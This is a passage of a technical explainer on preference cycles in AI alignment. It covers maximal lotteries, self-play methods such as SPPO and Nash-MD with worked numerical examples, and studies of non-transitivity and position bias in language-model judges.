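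Shi and colleagues warn that more can go wrong in a cycle if the predictions for the two orders of a pair don't add up to 100%. Suppose that three responses form a cycle of two-thirds majorities, and a fourth narrowly loses to each of them, with 49% support. The preference model underestimates whichever response comes first, predicting 60% where the truth is 67%, 20% where it is 33%, and 48% where it is 49%. If the policy's responses always come first, the predicted win rate against an even mix of the cycle is 48% for the fourth response, but only 43% for each member of the cycle. The equilibrium policy could therefore always write the one response that loses to all the others, even though the model predicts every majority correctly.

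Many preference models that process both responses together have this weakness, but the general preference model does not. If it also correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair, its equilibrium gives probability only to responses in the Smith set.

Shi and colleagues also ask whether a different payoff could make a policy choose responses in proportion to the population's preferences, which they call *preference matching*. If 80% of people preferred one of two responses, a matching policy would produce it 80% of the time, while the maximal lottery would produce it every time. They prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches preferences in this way, even if the population follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

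A developer who wants proportional representation has to accept that a majority may prefer a different policy. Suppose the chatbot drew one of the 20 people at random and gave that person's favourite answer. It would write A 45% of the time, C 35% and B 20%, so every first choice would count equally. But a policy of always writing A would beat this one by 54% to 46%.

### Different answers to the same question

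Two users who ask a lottery-trained chatbot the same question may get different answers purely by chance. Chatbots already vary their wording, but the lottery could also change the substance of an answer. The lottery also protects the group only until a response is drawn. It picks C two-thirds of the time, and 12 of the 20 people would then prefer B.

The best defence of the lottery is that nobody can propose a better alternative before the draw, whereas a fixed answer in a cycle always has one. The lottery may also help when people return to the same model many times. Halpern and colleagues suggest that sampling from several policies can keep a model from repeating a few high-reward responses, especially in creative work. Someone who asks once for advice gains little from that variety. A developer could at least keep each user's draw fixed, so the chatbot doesn't contradict itself from one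 day to the next.

The chatbot may not need to give everyone the same answer. It could show A, B and C together and let each person in the group pick their favourite. It could also learn each user's preferences and answer accordingly, though Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. The case for a lottery is strongest where neither option is practical.

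### How strongly people care

A majority margin counts a mild preference the same as an intense one. This can make the lottery either better or worse than a fixed answer for the same 20 rankings. Suppose first that everyone values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last at 0. Now suppose instead that the nine people who prefer A to C hardly care, and value their first two choices at 0.02 and 0.01. The seven with the ranking C, A, B value C at 1 and A at 0.01, and the four with the ranking B, C, A value B at 1 and C at 0.99. These are the average values for the group:

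| Policy | Evenly spaced values | Strong feelings for C over A |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Always C | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.50 | 0.39 |

A developer can't tell from the rankings alone which column describes the group. The lottery is a hedge that gives up some value in the first case to avoid a disaster in the second.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how good a hedge the lottery is. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1. The probability that a user prefers *y* to *y′* is a logistic function of β times the difference in utility, so a larger β means more consistent choices. The *distortion* of a method is the worst possible ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the average utility that the method's policy delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users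 get half the average utility they could have had.

For maximal lotteries the distortion is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

They prove that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee less than this if there are many responses. For ordinary reward training without a penalty, which always picks the response with the highest Borda score, their upper bound is the square of the same expression:

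| β | How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Upper bound for reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for reward training may be lower than the values in the last column. Gölz and colleagues show that with three or more responses, it is always worse than the lottery's worst case, and at least about twice as bad when β is large.

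Their proof for the lottery uses the fact that nothing beats it, including the policy with the highest average utility. If *U* is average utility, this gives

$$0 \;\le\; P(\text{lottery} \succ \text{best}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,U_{\text{lottery}} - \ell\,U_{\text{best}}\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second inequality comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which has a slope of β/4 when the difference in utility is zero and flattens as the difference grows. Its average slope up to the largest possible difference is βℓ. Rearranging shows that the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's, and this factor is the formula for the distortion.

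The flattening is also why no method can do better. Suppose that β = 5 and that 2.5% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference then balances the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits evenly. The minority's response has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but a developer with one comparison per person cannot identify it from the labels.

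The gap between the methods can grow much larger when training must keep the policy close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which annotators mostly see comparisons with a popular response that the reference model almost never writes. Training can't move the policy far enough to produce that response often, so the choice is between two others. Their rewards depend almost entirely on how each does against the popular one, and a tiny minority with intense preferences can decide which scores higher. At β = 10, one person in 5,000 is enough to make reward training choose a response with about 1/500 of the alternative's average utility. The lottery compares the available policies directly, and its guarantee stays the same.

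This case is extreme because annotators would have to see the popular response more than 20,000 times as often as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward training can do when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. Their results concern worst cases, so they don't imply that a lottery serves the average user better in an ordinary group. With evenly spaced utilities, for example, the 20 people are better off with A than with the lottery.

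The guarantee also weakens as people more consistently choose the response they prefer. If everyone always did so, however slight the preference, their comparisons would contain no information about its strength. Asking each person for more comparisons may help more than changing the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per person can reveal enough about the different types of annotator to optimize average utility or a more egalitarian goal.

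### Facts and safety

Liu and colleagues argue that a single answer is most harmful when a prompt asks for an opinion, and the case for mixing is much weaker when it asks for a fact. If the three answers were different doses of a medicine, nobody would want the chatbot to pick one at random. A maximal lottery would always choose the correct dose if most annotators recognized it, because that dose would be the Condorcet winner. But annotators who don't know the answer can produce a cycle by guessing, and the lottery would then randomize over the doses as if the guesses were real differences of opinion. Developers would do better to check a reliable source or ask experts.

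Majority support doesn't make an answer safe either. If B contained dangerous instructions, the lottery for the group of 20 would still select it in one conversation out of nine, which could be a great many conversations for a popular chatbot. A reward-trained policy that always wrote A would avoid B in this case, but only because A scored higher. If B were the Condorcet winner, the lottery would always select it.

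A developer could remove unacceptable answers first and hold the lottery among the rest. Without B, the cycle disappears and C beats A by 11 to 9, so the chatbot would always write C. Excluding B only for safety reasons would then also settle the choice between A and C.

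## Training by self-play when preferences cycle

The lottery for the group of 20 takes only a few lines of arithmetic because there are three answers. A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to list the margins between them and solve for the probabilities. Self-play methods instead approach the lottery gradually. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and a preference model compares them. Training then raises the probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers the probability of the others. The updated model writes the responses for the next round.

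The lottery is defined with two players, but Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model playing against itself is enough. Two players that start with the same policy face the same problem and make the same update, so they remain identical. The paper's method, SPO, rewards each response by the share of comparisons it wins.

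Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently developed a version for language models with almost the same name, SPPO. It approximates this update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

Here *P*(*y* ≻ π_t) is the chance that *y* beats a response drawn from the current policy, and η is the step size. Rescaling the probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response. SPPO avoids this by training the network to bring log(π_{t+1}/π_t) close to η(*P* − ½) for each sampled response. With η = 1, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons should become about 11% more likely. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, treats SPPO as the special case of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) in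 which the current policy is its own reference.

### Going round the cycle

In the three-voter cycle, each majority is two thirds and the maximal lottery gives each response a third. Suppose the policy starts with 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, and η = 3. Against this policy, A wins 50% of the time, B 45.8% and C 54.2%. C does best because it beats A, the most common response. One update gives 49.8% A, 22.0% B and 28.2% C.

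C continues to grow until it is the most common response, which helps B, and B's growth then helps A. The averages in this table include every policy up to that step:

| Step | Policy: A | B | C | Average: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 41% | 17% | 42% | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| 8 | 22% | 23% | 55% | 39% | 20% | 41% |
| 12 | 13% | 45% | 42% | 31% | 25% | 44% |
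| 16 | 20% | 62% | 19% | 28% | 33% | 40% |
| 20 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| 24 | 68% | 17% | 15% | 34% | 35% | 31% |

After 24 steps, the policy has circled the equal mix once and is further from it than when it started. A rival that always wrote C would beat this policy 58.6% of the time, but no rival could beat the average policy more than 50.7% of the time.

Smaller steps make the path closer to a closed loop, but they never bring the policy nearer to the equal mix. In one step, the KL divergence from the equal mix to the policy changes by

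$$\log \sum_{y} \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\,(P(y \succ \pi_t) - 1/2)}$$

The exponent averages zero under π_t, because a policy wins half of its comparisons with itself. Since the exponential curve bends upwards, the sum is at least one and its logarithm at least zero. The divergence therefore grows at every step unless the policy starts at the equal mix.

The average improves because A gains when B is more common than C and loses when C is more common than B. When A returns to roughly its old share, these gains and losses have nearly cancelled, so B and C must have been about equally common on average. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs.

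For general preferences, the usual guarantee is that after *T* rounds, with a step size proportional to 1/√*T*, no rival can beat the average policy by more than a constant times 1/√*T*, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The constant depends on how improbable the rival's responses are under the starting model. A paragraph can easily have a probability below *e*⁻²⁰⁰, in which case the bound takes several hundred rounds to rule out even a rival that wins every time, whereas experiments with language models often stop after three.

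Developers also normally deploy the last policy. To deploy the average, they would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each request, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls impractical for large networks. Averaging the networks' parameters takes fewer resources, but it doesn't generally produce the average of their output probabilities.

### Making the last policy converge

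Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make the last policy converge by pulling it towards a reference policy. At each step their algorithm, Nash-MD, first blends the current policy with the reference by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities. It then applies the multiplicative update to this blend, using win rates against the blend. If τ is the strength of the pull and π*_τ the resulting equilibrium, they prove that

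$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1 - \eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2$$

The pull shrinks the distance by a fixed proportion, while the step adds an error of at most 2η². If the steps get smaller at the right rate, the distance after *T* steps is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)).

This guarantee covers the policy that a developer would deploy, but the equilibrium belongs to a different game, in which both players pay a penalty for moving away from the reference. If the reference in the three-voter cycle is 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, the equilibrium depends on τ as follows:

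| τ | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24% | 26% | 54.3% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 23% | 35% | 53.2% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 50.3% |

A weak pull (small τ) leads to a result close to the maximal lottery, but it weakens the guarantee. If τ is ten times smaller, reaching the same bound takes about a hundred times as many steps.

A developer might want to keep the policy close to its reference even when preferences don't cycle. *RSPO* (2025) points out that SPPO can move a policy far from its reference over several rounds, and that a preference model may be unreliable on the unfamiliar responses that result. RSPO adds regularization to SPPO to limit this drift.

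Extragradient methods can make the last policy converge without changing the game. They take a trial step, calculate the win rates against the trial policy, then return to the starting point and use those win rates for the real step. In the example, the trial step leads to 49.8% A, 22.0% B and 28.2% C. The real step leads to 48.6%, 22.5% and 28.8%, which is slightly closer to the equal mix than the starting policy was. Near the equal mix, the ordinary update with η = 3 increases the distance by about 4% per step, whereas the extragradient update reduces it by about 4%. However, each extragradient step needs two rounds of comparisons. Optimistic methods avoid the trial step by extrapolating from the previous step's win rates.

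These calculations assume that training can set each response's probability independently. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the more realistic case in which the probabilities depend on shared parameters. It proves that the last policy converges with high probability under a simple self-play method equivalent to Online IPO, but its analysis also suggests that the method may be unstable. To address this, it proposes Nash Prox, which embeds self-play in a proximal-point method. In its ideal form, a proximal-point method chooses each new policy to do well against itself, rather than against its predecessor, while staying close to that predecessor.

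Few experiments test self-play on preferences known to cycle. Swamy and colleagues created intransitive preferences in simulated control tasks by combining groups of raters with different preferences. SPO consistently found the mixed equilibrium, while training with a reward model always led to a deterministic policy. Munos and colleagues calculate the equilibrium for a population with cyclic preferences, but their experiment uses text summarization.

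The colour experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* is a closer test because it trained a language model on cyclic preferences. The policy settled on choosing each of the three colours about a third of the time. However, the measures that kept the policy exploring also pulled it towards this equal mix, which may be why it settled instead of cycling.

### Results with preference models that can hold a cycle

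Munos and colleagues compared 14 summarization policies, using PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. The best policy blended in the reference with a weight of 12.5%. It beat all the others and won 59.8% of its comparisons with a policy trained by standard RLHF. A policy trained by plain self-play won only 48.9% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. Munos and colleagues don't claim that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the two approaches used different preference models and the researchers had not tuned the settings thoroughly.

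Their results also contain a small cycle. The RLHF policy beat plain self-play with 51.1%, plain self-play beat the version with a 50% blend with 50.1%, and that version beat the RLHF policy with 50.1%. These narrow margins could easily be noise.

Much of the later evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model judge compares a policy's responses with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Such judges tend to score long responses higher, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if the responses were equally long. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with SPPO, using a small preference model that reads both responses together. Their length-controlled win rates were 28.53% for Mistral-7B and 38.77% for Llama-3-8B. SPPO can improve a model on this benchmark, but these results don't show whether the preference model's ability to represent cycles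 contributed.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests this more directly by training the same Llama-3-8B model against either a Bradley–Terry reward model (BT) or a general preference model (GPM). It also introduces *general preference optimization* (GPO), which replaces SPPO's win probabilities with average log-odds. GPO therefore aims at the lottery based on log-odds, and SPPO at the one based on margins. As with SPPO, the convergence guarantee is for the average policy. These are the AlpacaEval results after three rounds:

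| Preference model size and method | Raw: BT | Raw: GPM | Length-controlled: BT | Length-controlled: GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 65% |

In all four comparisons, the GPM had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate, so its advantage probably comes from longer responses. A preference model can reward length without having cyclic preferences, so these results don't show a benefit from representing cycles.

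Huang and colleagues repeated the SPPO comparison in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, and the length-controlled deficit did not recur. With 2B preference models, the GPM reached 40.25% after three rounds and the reward model 40.08%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the change, including the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4-Turbo, and the starting policy, which scored ten points higher than the earlier one.

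### Changing the preferences during training

SPPO and the related method INPO use a fixed preference model throughout training. Huang and colleagues propose *dynamic self-play preference optimization* (DSPPO), which changes the preferences from round to round. It uses their hybrid model, whose score is the sum of a difference in rewards, *s*_T, and a score from the vectors, *s*_C. In round *t*, DSPPO moves a weight of λ/√*t* from *s*_C to *s*_T, so that it trains on

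$$s_t = s_T + s_C + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\,(s_T - s_C)$$

The idea is to teach the policy general quality first and introduce the cyclic part later. Both weights approach one as *t* grows, and the average policy still converges to the equilibrium of the full preferences at a rate of 1/√*T*.

The main experiments use λ = 1 and stop after three rounds, so the cyclic part never reaches half its full weight. Its weight is 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the rewards have weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58. If the model had perfectly split the group of 20's preferences into an ordered and a cyclic part, all three rounds would train on the order A, C, B, which contains no cycle. C's majority over A would not reappear until round 32.

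These are the third-round results. Arena-Hard also uses a model judge, but with more difficult prompts.

| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: 2B | 8B | Arena-Hard: 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08% | 40.56% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25% | 41.14% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.00% | 40.62% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, DSPPO | 44.75% | 41.90% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

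DSPPO came first in every column. Its lead over ordinary reward training was about five or six points with the 2B preference models but only about one point with the 8B models. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a sampling error of roughly 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, DSPPO with the 8B preference model scored 7.86, below both the hybrid with SPPO (8.21) and the untrained starting policy (8.07).

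The gains are hard to attribute to cycles because DSPPO reduces the weight of the cyclic part in every round. A test of other values of λ also raises doubts about whether that part is cyclic. With λ = −2, the rewards have a negative weight in all three rounds, so training favours responses that the reward part scores lower. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 33.13% to 37.27%. The vectors most likely also contain much of the general order of quality, as their non-zero average in the smaller hybrid model suggested.

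*S-SPPO* (2026) also modifies the preferences, but by adjusting the margins according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are. This could help with near-duplicates, but in a cycle of three responses it can change the lottery that training aims at, because each response's probability depends on the margin between the other two.

None of these benchmarks contains known cycles, and all of them use model judges, which can be unreliable. Huang and colleagues checked their AlpacaEval judge against one human annotator, who agreed with it on 442 of 500 pairs. Two other GPT judges also ranked reward training, the GPM and DSPPO in the same order. These checks support the scores as measures of which responses people like, but they don't test how a policy handles a cycle.

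AlpacaEval also compares every policy with the same fixed opponent, which favours a policy that exploits that opponent over one that no rival can beat. If the opponent always wrote A in the three-voter cycle, a policy that always wrote C would win two thirds of the time, while one that had converged to the maximal lottery would win only half the time.

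## Cycles in the verdicts of language models used as judges

In AlpacaEval, the judge reads a request and two responses labelled "m" and "M", then names the better one. The benchmark records the probability that the judge assigns to each label, so a preference can be 0.9 or 0.55 rather than just a win or a loss. One system's win rate against another is the average of these preferences over all requests. AlpacaEval ranks systems by their win rates against a fixed baseline system, because comparing every pair would take many more judgments.

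If the win rates form a cycle, the choice of baseline decides who wins. Suppose that a judge prefers A's responses to B's on 80% of requests, B's to C's on 60%, and C's to A's on 55%, the same rates as in the group of 20. We can use any of the three systems as the baseline and give it 50% against itself:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 55% | C, A, B |
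| B | 80% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 45% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it only compares systems with a baseline, the ranking depends on which system is the baseline. Across the three possible baselines, each system comes first once and last once. With B as the baseline, for example, A comes first and C comes last, but the judge never compares A with C. Reward training had the same problem when annotators never compared one of the pairs.

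A leaderboard can depend on its baseline even without a cycle. If A beats B on 55% of requests, A beats a fourth system D on 60%, and B beats D on 65%, the majorities rank the systems A, B, D, but a leaderboard with D as its baseline puts B first. Apart from ties, all baselines give the same order exactly when the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because under that condition the better of two systems does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

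A judge's overall win rates can also form a cycle even when its verdicts on each request are consistent. If its rankings on 20 requests matched those of the 20 people, its win rates would equal the group's vote shares and form the same cycle. Cycles on single requests and cycles in the overall win rates therefore need separate tests.

### Two measures of non-transitivity

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on AlpacaEval, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge existing responses from 20 systems. Each judge compared every pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four preferences.

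Their hard measure, PNT, is the percentage of requests on which the verdicts about three systems are non-transitive. If *I* is the set of requests,

$$\mathrm{PNT}(A,B,C) = \frac{100}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the verdicts on } A, B, C \text{ for request } i \text{ are non-transitive}\big]$$

An average preference between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. With ties, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes. Fourteen are non-transitive, but only two of these are cycles. The others include cases where the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, which is reasonable for a judge that detects only larger differences.

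The soft measure, SNTD, uses the probabilities themselves. Let φ_AB be the judge's probability of preferring A to B, and let *s*_AB be its log-odds. In a Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up, so the other two comparisons predict this one:

$$\hat\phi_{AB} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{AC}-s_{BC})}}$$

(The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) SNTD is the average gap between the observed and predicted probabilities for the three pairs:

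$$\mathrm{SNTD} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{JSD}(\phi_{AB}\|\hat\phi_{AB}) + \mathrm{JSD}(\phi_{BC}\|\hat\phi_{BC}) + \mathrm{JSD}(\phi_{AC}\|\hat\phi_{AC})\big]$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. If a judge gives probabilities of 0.80 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.70 for A over C, the hard measure detects no violation. The soft measure is above zero because the first two probabilities imply 0.86 for the third.

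Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three systems, with large or small gaps between their AlpacaEval win rates. The "no tie band" columns count violations without treating preferences near 0.5 as ties, so almost all of the violations counted are true cycles.

| Systems and their AlpacaEval win rates | GPT-4-Turbo: PNT | No tie band | SNTD | GPT-3.5-Turbo: PNT | No tie band | SNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
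| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 1.12% | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.25% | 0.259 |
| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 1.86% | 0.263 |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 1.99% | 0.263 |

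With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, all three figures are highest for the most closely matched systems. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they examined every triple of the 20 systems. We would expect this even from a judge with a single underlying ranking, because verdicts on nearly equal responses are close to random.

The paper describes GPT-3.5-Turbo as the more non-transitive judge, but this depends on how ties are counted. Over AlpacaEval's 805 requests, the four sets allow 3,220 possible violations. Without the tie band, the percentages correspond to 43 violations for GPT-4-Turbo and 42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, was undecided much more often but didn't produce more cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that once they averaged out the effect of order, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, kept its verdicts transitive. A low cycle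 rate therefore doesn't prove good judgement.

### Position bias and prompts

GPT-3.5-Turbo's undecided verdicts came mainly from position bias. On over 96% of requests, swapping the order of the responses reversed its preference in at least one of the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, but with the most closely matched systems it kept all three preferences after the swap on only 217 of the 805 requests. Its verdicts were non-transitive on one of those 217 requests and on 67 of the other 588.

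Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, since some violations remain when order has no effect. They suggest that the judge's criteria may be non-transitive. For this set of systems, only one request supports their conclusion about position bias. The comparison also can't show how many of the other 67 violations position bias caused, because order matters most when responses are close in quality, and such responses are more likely to produce cycles even without position bias.

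Showing GPT-4-Turbo both orders, rather than one chosen at random, reduced violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the closest systems. It slightly increased violations for GPT-3.5-Turbo, since averaging two opposite verdicts tends to produce a tie.

The researchers also tried six prompts on the closest set with GPT-4-Turbo. Some asked the judge to reason before answering, and some included a checklist of questions about the request:

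| Prompt | Requests where order never mattered | Violations | Violations, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct answer, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Asking the judge for reasoning made it less sensitive to order but more than doubled the violations. This may be because the judge picks a response with near certainty after arguing for it. If it argues for the other response when the order changes, the two verdicts average to almost exactly 0.5 and count as a tie. The checklist made little difference to direct answers.

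### Round-robin comparison

Few of these violations remained in the overall win rates. GPT-4-Turbo produced no cycle among the 20 systems when it judged each comparison in both orders. When Xu and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The leaderboard still depended on the baseline. Using each system in turn as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the systems held the same position in all of them. On average, 61% of the systems held the same position in any two rankings. Since the full win rates contained no cycle, the changes must have come from the sizes of the margins. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus by 72% to 28%, while GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus by 68% to 32%. Differences this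 small can swap two neighbouring systems.

Xu and colleagues propose a *round-robin* tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of systems and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. To test it, they compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous responses. The figures are Kendall correlations, which depend on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order:

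| Method | Correlation | Pairs out of order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, length-controlled | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 86.3% | 13 |

The round robin corrected four or five pairs, and adjusting for the judge's preference for long responses corrected about 18. This bias, which all the comparisons shared, was a larger problem here than the choice of baseline.

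A round robin needs no baseline, but any cycle in the verdicts remains. The three systems at the start of this section would rank A, C, B, the same order as the responses for the group of 20. Adding a near-copy of one system could still change that order.

When every system is matched against every other, the number of matches grows with the square of the number of systems. Xu and colleagues reduce it with a tournament called SWIM, which matches each new system against a few opponents of similar estimated strength. Adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 takes five matches instead of 20, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena was nearly the same.

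### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues' judges both date from 2023. Later studies use other tasks and count violations differently, so their figures don't form a trend.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and three open models compare pairs of summaries, with eight summaries for each of 30 documents. When the criterion was coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed strict cycles. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even at these low rates, a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Mistral-Small's cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst one, 30% of triples were cyclic, more than the 25% expected from random verdicts. Some of the cycles may come from position bias, because each judge compared each pair three times and so can't have seen both orders equally often.

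*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests more recent judges on six responses to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the responses came from six models of different strength. In the hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two responses was swapped on 7% of pairs in the easy version and 25% in the hard version. For GPT-5-Chat, the share rose from 14% to 44%, a much larger increase than the "nearly a quarter" that the abstract gives for both models. The much smaller Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 39% of pairs in the hard version.

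Feng and colleagues also count how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. On hard questions the average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of the changes for Gemini and 6.54 for GPT-5-Chat and is not evidence of cycles. That leaves only about 0.3 and 0.2 changes per question for contradictions across pairs.

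Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small judges, including GPT-5.4 nano and mini, on school texts and student essays and found no strict cycles. In 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. These percentages are consistent with samples of 243 triples from one collection and 225 from the other. With samples that small, a judge could have a cycle rate of about 1% and still show no cycles.

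Brocai and Becker argue that such inconsistencies matter less than their number suggests. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their scores, so reversing the verdict on a close pair has little effect on the ranking. Across their 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on widely separated pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. Non-transitivity correlated less strongly with accuracy, at −0.61, and that correlation was not statistically significant. They accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and leaderboards compare systems of nearly equal quality.

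The evidence on larger judges from 2026 concerns the order in which responses are shown, not cycles. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.4% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 87.6% and GPT-6 Luna for 78.5%. In Xu and colleagues' closest set, GPT-4-Turbo kept its preference on 70% to 72% of requests when it reasoned before answering. The newer judges may be less biased, but Han and Kim's pairs were not chosen to be close, so they may also have been easier to judge.

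Claude Opus 5.5 gave more consistent verdicts than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 83.0% consistent, but its ranking of nine systems was further from the human ranking. Opus disagreed with the human ranking on 6 of the 36 pairs, and Haiku disagreed on 2.

There seems to be no published count of cycles for the strongest judges of 2026, so it is too early to say that newer judges cycle less. On long answers, LFQA-HP-1M found more circular verdicts from Gemini-2.5 than from the older GPT-4o. Brocai and Becker also cite TrustJudge, which found that more capable judges are not always more consistent and that 85% to 90% of transitivity violations involve ties.

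### Filtering cycles out of training data

Developers often train a small evaluator on a larger model's verdicts, and the small model can learn the larger one's contradictions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *ELSPR* by removing the verdicts that cause the contradictions. For each question, they draw a tournament graph with a point for each response and an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner. If the verdict changes with the order of the responses, they draw arrows both ways and count the comparison as a tie.

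ELSPR then finds *strongly connected components*, groups in which following the arrows can lead from any response to any other. The responses in a cycle always belong to the same group. Within each group, ELSPR ranks the responses by how many arrows point to them, treats equal counts as ties, and keeps only the verdicts that agree with the new order. This leaves about 80% of the training data.

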